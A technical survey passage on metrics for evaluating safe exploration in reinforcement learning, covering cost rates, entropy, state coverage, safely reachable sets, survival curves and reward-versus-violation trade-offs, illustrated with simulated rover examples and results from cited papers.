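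TRPO-Lagrangian's results on Circle2D-3 show that an unsafe policy can also have a low EMCC. According to Eckel and colleagues, the agent went straight through the forbidden area. Its final policy took nine unsafe steps per episode, and nine consecutive steps out of 50 gives 0.18, close to its EMCC of 0.19. It therefore had the lowest EMCC of the five algorithms in the last two-thirds of training and the highest cost rate. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC alongside the cost curve, because a low, steady EMCC while cost stays above the budget means the agent has stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy.

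### Episodes that end early

The examples so far assume episodes of a fixed length. In many robot simulators, the episode ends when the robot falls over, which can make a bad agent look safe. For example, one walker might complete 1,000-step episodes with 20 unsafe steps in each, while another takes 10 unsafe steps and falls at step 50. The second has half as many unsafe steps per episode. But over 10,000 steps of training, the first has 10 episodes and 200 unsafe steps, while the second has 200 episodes, 2,000 unsafe steps and 200 falls. Their cost rates, 0.02 for the first and 0.2 for the second, correctly show that the first is safer.

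Agents can also learn to end episodes on purpose. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows this with a simulated pendulum that accumulates penalties until it leaves a permitted range. The optimiser can get stuck in a solution where the pendulum leaves the range immediately to avoid further penalties. A Lagrangian method creates the same incentive when the weighted penalty outweighs the reward for continuing. A common remedy is to give the agent a bonus for each step it stays up. Another is to penalise the fall itself, as Tomilin and colleagues do in their walker task.

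In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit, and a fall ends the episode. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, but also much shorter episodes. EMCC, which divides by episode length, was lower for SAC-LB (0.76) than for TRPO-Lagrangian (0.85), and Eckel and colleagues conclude that SAC-LB explored more safely at this stage. Over the rest of training, the order reversed by a wide margin, and SAC-LB ended with a cost of 369.

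Dividing the longest run of violations by episode length can overcorrect. A hopper that exceeds the limit for eight steps in a row and falls at step 10 gets a share of 0.8, while one that exceeds it for 700 steps in a row out of 1,000 gets 0.7. Falling perhaps makes the first hopper's behavior worse, but EMCC doesn't count falls, which belong in a survival curve. When episode lengths vary, the length of the run in steps is more informative than its share of the episode.

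Some training methods cut episodes short. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) ends an episode as soon as its total cost exceeds the budget, which saves time otherwise spent exploring forbidden states. With a budget of 25 and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, no episode can cost more than 26. An agent that is unsafe at every step therefore has a recorded cost of 26 per episode, barely over budget, but a cost rate of 1.

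## Diversity of the actions and states an agent tries

Idle, the rover that repeats one instrument action in one cell, never fails or incurs a cost, so it gets a perfect score on every measure described so far without exploring. To tell safe exploration from safe inactivity, a team also has to measure how varied the agent's actions and states are.

### Counting actions

The simplest measure is the number of distinct actions an agent takes. Idle takes one, Loop takes four, and Careful and Random take all eight. But an agent that takes one action 99.3% of the time and each of the other seven 0.1% of the time also scores eight.

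Entropy takes the frequencies into account. If pₐ is the share of steps on which the agent takes action a, the entropy of its actions in bits is

H = −Σₐ pₐ log₂ pₐ,

where unused actions add nothing. Entropy is 0 for an agent that always does the same thing and reaches its maximum, log₂ n, for an agent that uses n actions equally. For Careful, with four moves at 20% each and four instruments at 5% each,

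H = 4 × 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 4 × 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) = 1.86 + 0.86 = 2.72 bits.

Entropy is easier to picture when converted from bits into the effective number of actions, 2^H, which is the number of equally used actions that would give the same entropy. Careful has 6.6 effective actions, and the lopsided agent, which takes one action 99.3% of the time, has 1.06.

| Rover | Distinct actions | Entropy (bits) | Effective actions | Coverage of the 400 safe cells |
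|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25% |
| Loop | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3% |
| Careful | 8 | 2.72 | 6.6 | 75% |
| Random | 8 | 3 | 8 | 45% |

Random has higher action entropy than Careful because it uses its instruments as often as its wheels. Careful sees far more of the map, but a measure of actions alone cannot show this.

### Where the agent went

State-action coverage is the share of safely reachable state-action pairs that the agent has tried at least once. The rovers have eight actions in each of 400 cells, which gives 3,200 pairs, minus the moves that lead into pits. Loop tries one action in each of its 12 cells, so it covers about 0.4% of the pairs.

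State coverage ignores the actions and asks only which states the agent has visited. It gives the percentages in the table, assuming that all 400 safe cells are safely reachable. A rover that drives across a cell gets full credit for it, even if it never switches on an instrument there. (Goal coverage in the Safe-CRL results is something else, since it counts episodes instead of states.)

State coverage and state-action coverage can rank agents differently. *Neetyabhas* (2026), a study of learning algorithms that choose public policies in a simulated population, measured both over 750 exploration episodes. The algorithms that covered the most states did not cover the most state-action pairs.

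Coverage never falls as a run gets longer, so it should be reported with the number of steps taken. Over 100 episodes, Careful takes about 97,500 steps and Random takes 63,200, because so many Random rovers fall early. Some of the gap between Careful's 75% coverage and Random's 45% comes from this difference in steps.

One visit may also be too few to learn anything, particularly if the measurements are noisy. *Behavioral Exploration* (2025) gives a formula that rewards repeat visits, with N(s) as the number of visits to state s and λ as a small constant:

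coverage = 1 / Σₛ [ 1 / (N(s) + λ) ].

If λ is 1, an unvisited cell adds 1 to the sum and a cell with nine visits adds 0.1. The first visit to a cell therefore changes the score much more than the tenth visit does.

Another option is to calculate the entropy of state visits instead of actions. *Learning Complementary Routes for Scouting Persimmon Orchards during Shoot Growth with CoverShare* (2026), which trains a team of agents to inspect an orchard, divides this entropy by the logarithm of the number of valid states. The result runs from 0 to 1, which makes different maps easier to compare, but the scale is misleading. Loop spreads its visits evenly over 12 of 400 cells, so it scores log 12 / log 400, or 0.41, which looks much better than its 3% coverage. Converting the entropy to an effective number of cells avoids this problem.

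### A predictable policy can produce varied behaviour

Many papers report policy entropy, the entropy of the action probabilities in one state, usually averaged over the states visited. This measures how unpredictable the agent's next action is, but not how varied its actions and states were over the whole run.

Suppose Loop's 12 cells are the edge of a square four cells wide. In each cell, the rover always makes the same move. Its policy entropy is 0 bits everywhere, but over a whole lap it makes each of the four moves three times, which gives 2 bits. For a fixed policy the two quantities obey

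entropy of actions over the run = average policy entropy + information that the state gives about the action.

Loop's 2 bits come entirely from the last term. Random's 3 bits come entirely from its policy, because it behaves the same way in every cell.

Policy entropy can also be high when an agent's actions don't vary within an episode. Suppose an agent picks one of eight actions uniformly at random at the start of each episode and repeats it until the end. Its policy entropy is 3 bits at the moment of choice, but the entropy of its actions within any one episode is zero. Pooled over many episodes, its actions again have an entropy of 3 bits, so papers should state whether a reported entropy covers one episode or many.

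*Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) makes claims about how random its policies are and separately tests whether they also reach more varied states. It pooled 50,500 visited states per seed from fresh copies of the environment and found no consistent improvement in state entropy over SAC, a standard algorithm. The paper leaves the question open because results might differ on tasks that are harder to explore.

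### Whole trajectories

Coverage and entropy discard the order of events. Two agents may visit the same cells equally often, one by following a single fixed route and the other by taking a different route each time. Finding out whether a robot has several ways to do a job therefore requires comparing whole trajectories.

*Stability-Guided Exploration for Diverse Motion Generation* (2026) measures how different two paths are by their Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. For example, two parallel paths three cells apart have a distance of 3. The paper averages this distance over pairs of paths that end in the same stable state, so paths don't score as diverse just for ending in different places.

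A single detour can determine the Hausdorff distance between two otherwise identical paths. The measure also ignores direction. If Loop drives its square clockwise in one run and anticlockwise in the next, the distance between the runs is zero.

Training a network to tell behaviours apart can solve the direction problem. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) describes a method that gives an agent a randomly chosen code at the start of a run and trains a decoder to recover the code from the whole trajectory. The agent earns reward for behaviour the decoder can distinguish. A decoder that sees the order of the cells can tell a clockwise lap from an anticlockwise one. DIAYN, a related method, predicts the code from individual states, so if the states contain only positions, it would do no better than chance at telling the two laps apart.

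However, distinguishability is a weak form of diversity. Staying in one corner of the map and staying in the opposite corner are perfectly distinguishable behaviours, but together they cover only two cells.

### How to get a high score without exploring

Giving an action a second name raises action entropy if the agent uses both names. If Idle's controller lists its one instrument action twice and the rover alternates between the names, action entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit even though the rover's behavior has not changed. Grouping actions by their effects before counting them avoids this. The grouping may have to change from state to state. For example, driving north and driving east both leave a rover in the north-east corner of a walled yard where it is.

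Random jitter is harder to correct for. Suppose a rover tries its instruments in its home cell and occasionally drives one cell in a random direction and comes straight back. With suitable frequencies, it uses all eight actions equally and gets the full 3 bits of action entropy. The lack of exploration is immediately clear from its state coverage, which is only five cells, or 1.25% of the map. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns in general that more randomness doesn't guarantee meaningful diversity.

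Noise can inflate state coverage. If a parked rover's camera faces blowing dust and every distinct image counts as a state, the rover reaches a new state at every step. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *SUN* that counting visits stops working with images because nearly every image is unique. A team that knows the rover's positions can count those instead. Otherwise, it can try to learn which features matter. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a curiosity method that predicts from two successive observations which action the agent took between them. The features that help with this prediction are those the agent can influence, so they exclude the dust.

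Noise can make an entropy score misleading even when there are only three states. In an example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), an agent makes one choice and then stays in the resulting state. It can run a test that reveals which of two possible worlds it is in, or flip a fair coin that sends it to one of two end states. The test always has the same result in any one world, so the coin flip produces higher state entropy. An agent that maximises state entropy will therefore flip the coin without learning which world it is in.

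### Continuous actions and the size of the bins

A steering angle can take infinitely many values, so evaluators usually divide the range into bins and count how many the agent uses. If steering runs from −1 to 1, an agent that steers evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 covers a tenth of the range.

| Number of bins | Bins the agent uses | Entropy (bits) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
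| 20 | 2 | 1 | 23% |
| 200 | 20 | 4.32 | 57% |

The behaviour is the same in every row. Two agents can be compared only if the evaluator used the same bins for both. Even then, very fine bins are a problem because a run of 1,000 steps can fill at most 1,000 of them.

Evaluators can avoid bins by estimating entropy from the distance between each sample and its k-th nearest neighbour. Larger distances mean the samples are more spread out. This method estimates differential entropy, which replaces the sum over bins with an integral over a probability density. Differential entropy depends on the units. For the agent above, it is log₂ 0.2, or −2.3 bits. If the team records steering as a percentage, the same behaviour scores log₂ 20, or +4.3 bits. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) therefore compares such scores only within one environment, with the same number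 of dimensions, normalisation and k.

### Maximum-entropy exploration

State entropy became a training objective in its own right with Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*. They asked what an agent should learn when it has no reward at all, and one of their answers was to spread its time over the states as evenly as possible. The share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, is

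d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(agent is in s at step t),

and the aim is to maximise the entropy of d.

The direct approach of adjusting one policy bit by bit has no guarantee of success, because entropy is not a concave function of the policy. Blending two policies action by action can spread the agent less evenly than choosing one of them at the start of each run and sticking to it. Hazan and colleagues therefore build up a collection of policies:

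1. Measure how often the collection so far visits each state.
2. Give each state a reward that is higher the less often the collection visits it.
3. Train a new policy to maximise that reward.
4. Add the new policy to the collection with a small weight, and repeat.

At the start of a run, the agent picks one policy from the collection at random and follows it for the whole run. For a smooth objective, the number of rounds needed to get within a given distance of the best possible score doesn't depend on the number of states. Entropy isn't smooth, because its slope becomes infinite at unvisited states. The proof therefore uses a slightly altered entropy, for which the number of rounds grows with the number of states.

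The experiments were small. For two classic control problems, a car that must rock its way up a hill and a swinging pendulum, the researchers divided the states into grids of 90 and 64 cells. The agents learned to reach the accessible cells within a few rounds, and their entropy kept rising. On the four-legged Ant, the number of distinct floor positions visited in a fixed time, averaged over 20 repeats, also rose as the collection grew.

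Such a method can measure only a small part of a large state space, such as Ant's. The researchers reduced Ant's 29-dimensional state to seven dimensions and divided two of them into 16 bins each and the other five into 15, giving 194 million cells. They estimated the visit frequencies in each round from 100,000 steps, which could reach at most 0.05% of those cells. The count of floor positions is therefore more informative.

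Later work has reduced the computation needed and widened the choice of objective. Kulkarni's *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) avoids the repeated runs used to estimate visit frequencies and reaches competitive entropy in deterministic grid worlds. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026) proposes a family of objectives for state-action pairs that give diminishing credit for revisiting a pair the agent has already visited often.

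### Comparing exploration methods

Kayal and colleagues compared four ways of rewarding an agent for diversity in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which the task reward is rare. One method gives a bonus of 1/√N for entering a state the agent has visited N times. The others are the curiosity method described above, a bonus for policy entropy, and DIAYN. They measured the task reward, how long the agent took to find it, policy entropy, and coverage of positions and observations.

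Counting states gave the best exploration when the agent received a compact description of the grid. It did much worse with colour images as input, mostly because the images were hard to learn to represent. The policy-entropy bonus suffered less from the change, though it was not always the best choice. DIAYN did not help exploration. Kayal and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of learning the skills and partly to DIAYN's objective, which rewards behaviours that can be told apart rather than even coverage of states. Training for diversity of actions, states or skills may therefore do little for the other two.

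The SUN experiments compared coverage with state entropy on mazes and simulated control tasks, with 20 seeds each. SUN chooses where the agent should go by multiplying how reachable each place is by how rarely the agent has been there. The two rival methods, AdaGoal and DISCOVER, measure novelty by how much several neural networks disagree. Each score below is a measure averaged over all of training, which favors methods that explore quickly, and then over the middle half of the runs.

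| Method | Coverage | Normalised state entropy |
|---|---|---|
| SUN | 0.860 | 0.891 |
| AdaGoal | 0.787 | 0.851 |
| DISCOVER | 0.742 | 0.827 |
| Random actions | 0.402 | 0.705 |

Both measures rank the methods in the same order, but the entropy column makes random actions look better than they are. In most of these tasks, the researchers divided each of two dimensions into 50 bins, giving 2,500 cells. At that size, an entropy of 0.891 corresponds to about 1,060 equally visited cells, and 0.705 to about 250.

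The measures differed more on individual tasks. In the grid worlds, every method reached full coverage, and only entropy showed that some of them kept returning to the same few places. An AdaGoal run beat a DISCOVER run 51% of the time on coverage and 60% of the time on entropy. Entropy can also fall without exploration getting worse. On a pendulum task, SUN's entropy fell during training because the agent could reach the rare positions only by swinging repeatedly through the common ones, so it had to visit states less evenly to visit more of them.

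One of the grid worlds contains a room that the agent can enter by accident and cannot leave. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues count visits to this room like any others, and criticise rival methods for visiting it unevenly. This is reasonable in a simulator with resets. But a rover on Mars that got trapped this way would have failed, and a coverage score that counts such visits would still give it credit.

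### The safely reachable set

Dividing by all the states on the map is also unfair to a careful agent, because some of them may be impossible to visit safely. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, define exactly what such an agent could hope to cover. Every state s has a safety value r(s), unknown at first, which must not fall below a threshold h. The agent can measure this value to within an error ε, and it knows that the value changes by at most L per unit of distance. It begins in a small set S of states that it knows to be safe. A new state s has to pass three tests:

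1. Safe. Some state s′ in S, at distance D from s, satisfies r(s′) − ε − L × D ≥ h. If the safety value at s′ is 5, the error 1, the threshold 0 and the greatest change 2 per metre, the agent can count on everything within 2 metres.
2. Reachable. One action leads from a state in S to s.
3. Able to return. A path leads from s back to S through states that pass the safety test.

The agent adds the states that pass all three tests to S, then applies the tests again from the larger set. When no more states can be added, S is the safely reachable set, which is the natural denominator for coverage. If 100 of the 400 safe cells on the rovers' map lay at the bottom of a drop that no rover could climb, Careful's 300 cells could be complete coverage instead of 75%.

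The return test is the main difference between this set and an ordinary map of safe places. A crater floor may be flat and harmless, and a rover may be able to drive down to it, but the floor is outside the set if the walls are too steep for the rover to climb back out.

Turchetta and colleagues' SafeMDP algorithm estimates the safety values from its measurements and moves only through states that pass the tests with high confidence. It measures the most uncertain of the states that might enlarge the set. They proved that, with high probability, it eventually explores the whole safely reachable set, up to the measurement error, without entering an unsafe state.

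They tested it on a model of 120 by 70 metres of real Martian terrain, divided into one-metre squares. A simulated rover could move in four directions and might suffer damage if it tried to climb a slope steeper than 30°. The researchers set the safety limit at 25° to leave a margin. Because driving down a slope can be safe when driving back up is not, they judged safety for each move instead of each square. The rover started on flat ground near a hill too steep to climb and a crater that it could enter but not leave. Each strategy ran for 525 rounds or until it first attempted an unsafe move. The rover took one measurement per round and usually made many moves between measurements.

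| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area with no unsafe move |
| SafeMDP without the preference for states that enlarge the set | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
| Safety limit without the return test | Soon got stuck with no safe way onward |
| No safety limit | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after exploring a little |

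The strategy without the return test never attempted a forbidden slope, so a violation count would give it a perfect score even though its coverage was close to zero.

The experiment supports the method less firmly than the theorem does. The researchers replaced the cautious confidence setting that the proof requires with a fixed, looser one, and they had to tune other settings to get both safety and good exploration. The looser setting is meant to provide safety in each round, not over all 525 together. Also, only an evaluator with the complete map could calculate the 80% figure.

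SafeMDP left out some safe moves near the crater, where it would have needed more data to be confident, so the area it missed was not a random sample. Similarly, in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), a separate safety policy took over when a simulated cart on a track was at risk, and the cart reached its goals less often when they lay near the ends of the track. A map of the missed areas is therefore worth publishing alongside the percentage, especially if the agent will later work near an edge.

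Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use the same three tests with a faster way of estimating safety. On another piece of Martian terrain, their method finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while an earlier method took 10.73 seconds and had one. They report that their method certified 1,979 safe states, against 674 for the earlier method. But the terrain is a grid of 40 by 40 cells, and one-sixth of them are unsafe, so only about 1,330 are safe. Since 1,979 can't be a count of distinct safe cells, Murali and colleagues need to explain what they counted to support the claim that their method found nearly three times as many safe states.

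## Reading survival and diversity together

An agent that does nothing survives perfectly, and an agent that acts at random has the greatest action diversity. Either number alone would therefore put a useless agent at the top. The four rovers show what happens when a team uses both:

| Rover | Survival rate at step 1,000 | Action entropy (bits) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25% |
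| Loop | 1.00 | 2 | 3% |
| Careful | 0.95 | 2.72 | 75% |
| Random | 0.37 | 3 | 45% |

We can plot survival against action entropy on one chart and against coverage on another. One agent beats another on a chart if it is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. On each chart, the agents that no other agent beats form the Pareto frontier.

On the first chart, Loop beats Idle, and every rover except Idle is on the frontier. Random is there because no rover has higher entropy, even though it fails in 63 out of 100 episodes. On the second chart, Careful beats Random on both survival and coverage, so only Loop and Careful are on the frontier. Random therefore looks like a reasonable compromise if diversity is measured by entropy, but a mistake if it is measured by coverage. Coverage is the better measure for a rover that has to survey a planet.

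### Failures cut exploration short

Coverage depends on survival, because a rover that has fallen into a pit visits no more cells. Random's falls therefore count against it twice, lowering both its survival rate and its total coverage.

Dividing by steps overcorrects, favoring agents that fail early, because new cells are easiest to find at the start. Careful finds 3.1 new cells per 1,000 steps and Random finds 2.8, which makes them look almost equal. Suppose a rover finds 100 new cells in its first 100 steps and another 100 in the next 900. Its rate is 1 cell per step if it falls at step 100, but only 0.2 if it survives all 1,000 steps.

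A fairer method is to compare coverage at equal step counts. Careful reaches Random's total of 63,200 steps after about 65 episodes. New cells become rarer as episodes accumulate, so we expect Careful to have found at least 65% of its 300 cells by then, or about 194, which is still more than Random's 180. This comparison leaves out rover losses, which are about three for Careful and 63 for Random at this point, so the team still has to report survival separately.

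### Counting only the survivors

A team could instead measure diversity only in the runs that survived, which all have the same length. The trouble is that different agents survive on different maps. Suppose two more rovers, Dasher and Plodder, each make one run on 50 open maps and 50 maps full of pits:

| Rover | Open maps | Maps full of pits |
|---|---|---|
| Dasher | Survives and visits 250 cells | Visits 40 cells, then falls |
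| Plodder | Survives and visits 300 cells | Survives and visits 100 cells |

Plodder does better on both kinds of map. Yet the average among survivors is 250 cells for Dasher and 200 for Plodder, because Dasher's average leaves out the hard maps.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare quality of life between two treatments and some patients die before the assessment. Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026), in *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework*, show that comparing the survivors of each treatment means comparing different kinds of people. Pham, Kahan and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death*, add that leaving out the dead doesn't answer any clear question. They illustrate four alternatives with a cancer trial in which nearly 40% of the patients had died by week eight. All four can be applied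 to rovers:

- Give failed runs a score of zero. Dasher averages 125 cells and Plodder 200.
- Count what each rover found before it failed. Dasher averages 145 and Plodder 200.
- Use only the maps on which both rovers survive. Dasher averages 250 and Plodder 300.
- Estimate what each rover would have found if it could not fail.

The last two are difficult in medicine. Each patient receives only one treatment, so nobody can observe who would have survived both, and it is unclear what a trial in which nobody could die would mean. A simulator makes both much easier. The team can run both rovers on the same map with the same random events, and it can fill in the pits to see where a rover would have gone next.

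Scoring failures as zero suits a mission that gets its data only when the rover returns, and counting cells up to the failure suits one where the rover transmits data as it goes. Filling in the pits measures exploration alone, so it gives a reckless rover full credit for places it would not have reached with the pits there.

### New cells per failure

Dividing the number of cells visited by the number of failures shows how much each policy explores per rover lost. Careful visits 300 cells and loses about five rovers, or about 60 new cells per failure. Random visits 180 cells and loses 63 rovers, or 2.9 new cells per failure.

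The ratio is undefined for Idle and Loop, which never fail. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar score, the number of completed tasks divided by the number of safety violations, and adds 1 to both to avoid dividing by zero. With the same correction, Idle scores 2, Loop 13, Careful 50 and Random 2.8. The order looks sensible, but a rover that circled the same 60 cells forever without failing would score 61 and beat Careful, which saw five times as much of the map.

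The ratio also depends on the length of the test. In another 100 episodes, Careful could find at most 100 more cells and would lose about five more rovers. Its score would fall from 60 to 40 or less, although its behaviour had not changed.

Despite these flaws, a ratio is useful when researchers need a single number to compare settings. Thananjeyan and colleagues used one to choose the best settings for their algorithm and for each of the several others they compared it with. Their algorithm trains one policy for the task and another that takes over when a learned predictor considers a violation too likely. In six simulated tasks, its ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method, and on a physical surgical robot it was about three times as high. For one task, in which the robot had to lift a block without toppling its neighbours, the paper reports successes and violations separately.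 The best version of the algorithm had the most successes and the fewest violations, so the ratio did not obscure a trade-off between the two in that task.

### Safe Stochastic Explorer

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports violation rates alongside the number of states explored. SafeMDP, the algorithm that explored the Martian terrain, and its successor GoOSE both assume that an action always leads to the same place, but a real rover can skid. Safe Stochastic Explorer addresses this by applying similar tests of safety and ability to return to every place a skid could take the robot.

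In the main experiments, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering danger areas whose positions it didn't know. Entering one represents something irrecoverable, such as tipping over or setting off a landmine, so this report counts it as a failure. The baseline was GoOSE, which the researchers modified so that it could check the robot's next intended position and change the plan.

The experiments used eight maps. On a grid, the robot reached its intended cell with probability 0.35 and otherwise landed in one of the two diagonal cells beside that cell. In a second version, the robot could end up anywhere near its intended position. The "relaxed" methods in the table reduce their safety margin by 1% each time the robot runs out of places to go, down to a fixed minimum.

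| Experiment | Method | Reached goal | Violated safety | States explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 trials | Baseline | 35% | 65% | 564 |
| Grid, 80 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% | 1,747 |
| Continuous, 425 trials | Baseline | 41.8% | 49.8% | 172 |
| Continuous, 425 trials | Baseline, relaxed | 48.2% | 51.3% | 180 |
| Continuous, 425 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% | 267 |
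| Continuous, 425 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer, relaxed | 88.5% | 9.9% | 321 |

The advantage over the baseline is large in both versions, though with no violations in 80 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7% at 95% confidence. In the continuous version, both forms of Safe Stochastic Explorer had fewer violations and explored more states than both baselines. Neither form beats the other on both measures, so the two make up a Pareto frontier.

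The success rates help explain the difference between them. The standard form neither reached the goal nor violated safety in 23% of trials, compared with under 2% for the relaxed form. Relaxing the margin added 18 percentage points of successes and 3 points of violations. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much better a stranded robot is than a wrecked one, and on Mars it might not be much better.

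The number of states explored is harder to interpret. The count stops when the robot reaches its goal or violates safety, so the baseline scores low partly because safety violations cut its runs short. A robot that went straight to the goal would also score lower than one that wandered first. Shinde and colleagues describe the count as a measure of how long the robot was able to continue, which makes it closer to survival time than to coverage. Reporting states explored after equal numbers of moves would separate coverage from survival time.

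Dividing states explored by the violation rate gives about 3,900 states per violation for the standard form, 3,200 for the relaxed form and 350 for each baseline. The standard form scores highest, but this ratio does not reflect the many trials in which that form got stuck.

In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to cross a table without tipping any of the containers in its way too far. One setting of the method succeeded in 81.8% of trials and violated safety in 3.6%. A setting that assumed slightly more randomness succeeded in 76.4% and had no violations. The settings differ by only three successes and two violations in 55 trials, which is too few to show a real difference, even though the results resemble another frontier.

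### Raising the penalty for failure

Many algorithms have a setting that trades survival against exploration, and the simplest is the size of the penalty for failure. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) worked out how large this penalty needs to be. Their algorithm learns a model of how the robot moves and uses it to predict the next ten steps. Once a path enters an unsafe state, the reward is −C at every step from then on.

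Suppose an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps. Until then it can earn at most the highest possible reward, r_max, at each step. A safe action earns at least the lowest, r_min, at every step forever. With a discount factor γ, the safe action is always worth more if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.99, the penalty C has to exceed only 0.11 when failure is at most 10 steps away. When failure can be 500 steps away, C has to exceed 151, because discounting reduces the weight of a distant penalty.

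The researchers tested the algorithm on four simulated robots with five seeds each. An episode ended at the first violation, which meant falling over for three of the robots and touching the ground with its head for the fourth, a two-legged cheetah. When they fixed C at different values, a larger C led to substantially fewer violations, but the robot learned to earn reward more slowly.

A penalty that is too large may limit what an agent learns as well as slow its learning. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that heavy penalties for early violations can trap an agent in mediocre behaviour, because it stops exploring risky states that could lead to much higher rewards. Such an agent would still have an excellent survival curve.

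Thomas and colleagues plot reward against the total number of violations so far instead of against time. This shows how much reward each agent has achieved for a given number of violations, at every stage of training. But it doesn't show how fast agents learn, since an agent that needs ten times as many steps to reach the same point has the same curve.

### The survival bandit

The simplest model of this trade-off has no map at all. In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms after the levers on slot machines, without knowing how well each one pays. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, add the risk of ruin:

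1. The agent starts with a budget B.
2. In each round it picks an arm and receives a reward between −1 and 1, which it adds to the budget.
3. It stops when the budget reaches zero, which is ruin, or after T rounds.

One of their examples is a drug trial. Each arm is a medicine, each round is a patient, and an ethics committee sets in advance how badly the patients can do before the trial has to stop.

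In an ordinary bandit problem, a good algorithm's regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the arms are. Riou and colleagues prove that this is impossible when the agent can be ruined, because every trial of an unknown arm risks part of the budget and a ruined agent loses all the remaining rounds. For any policy, another policy earns more on some set of arms, by an amount proportional to the number of rounds, T. They therefore look for a Pareto-optimal policy, which no other policy can beat on one set of arms without doing worse on another.

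For any sensible policy over a long run, they argue informally that

expected reward ≈ probability of avoiding ruin × expected reward if ruin were impossible.

A ruined agent ends up having lost about B, which is negligible compared with what a survivor can earn over a long run. The two factors can favour different arms, as in their main experiment, which had a budget of 9 and three arms that paid −1, 0 or 1:

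| Arm | Chance of 1 | Chance of −1 | Average reward | Chance of ruin if played forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.20 | 100% |

The last column comes from a formula. If an arm gives a reward of 1 with probability p and −1 with probability q, the chance of ruin with a budget b is (q/p)^b, or 1 if q is at least as large as p. Arm 1 has the highest average reward, but arm 2 is much safer. An agent that knew this would play arm 2 until it had a comfortable budget and then switch to arm 1.

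An agent that doesn't know which arm is best can divide its budget into equal shares, here 3 per arm, and play each arm only while that arm's share lasts. Riou and colleagues call such policies EXPLOIT. The agent is ruined only if it loses all three shares, which has a probability of 0.8³ × 0.5³ × 1, or 6.4%. They prove that if a policy has a lower chance of ruin than this product on one set of arms, it has a higher chance than the product on another set.

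EXPLOIT policies survive well but explore too little. Such a policy can abandon arm 1 after three straight losses and spend the remaining rounds on arm 2, earning half as much. The researchers address this by dividing the budget again each time it grows past a certain threshold, so the policy can retry abandoned arms. If the thresholds are chosen to suit T, this policy is Pareto-optimal for total reward. The researchers conjecture that no policy can achieve this without knowing T.

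In 200 simulations of 20,000 rounds each, the new policy ended in ruin in 4.5% of runs and the best EXPLOIT policy in 5.5%. Two standard bandit algorithms did worse: UCB ended in ruin in 10% of runs and a form of Thompson sampling in 30%. The new policy also had the lowest regret. The EXPLOIT policy had about as much regret as Thompson sampling, despite its far lower rate of ruin, because it often stayed with a poorer arm until the end, which survival rates alone would not show.

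### One score or a frontier

A single score suits the survival bandit. The only harm ruin does in this model is to end the agent's earnings, so total reward already accounts for it. If ruin is worse than that, the score needs another term. Veroutis and Godin (2024), in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, add one for aversion to ruin. *Simple Modification of the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm by Generalized Weighted Averages* (2023) instead evaluates algorithms separately on their survival rate at each step and their budget.

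For the rovers, a single score requires an exchange rate between cells and lost rovers. A simple one is

score = cells visited − λ × rovers lost,

where λ is the number of cells that a rover is worth. Careful scores 300 − 5λ and Loop scores 12, so Careful wins if a rover is worth less than about 58 cells. Random loses to Careful at any price. Unlike the ratio, this score works for agents that never fail. A team may not know exactly what a rover is worth, but it can probably say whether it is more or less than 58 cells. The question is much harder if the failure could injure someone, and a score with a hidden exchange rate would answer it without anyone noticing.

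Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, a benchmark of industrial planning problems such as running a power grid, argue that a single number can obscure trade-offs between reward and violations. They first find the algorithms on the frontier, then score each one as

α × reward − (1 − α) × violations,

with both quantities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They repeat this for 101 values of α between 0 and 1 and see which algorithm wins most often. In two of the eight environments they compared, only one algorithm was on the frontier, so the weights didn't matter. In two others, five of the eight algorithms were on it.

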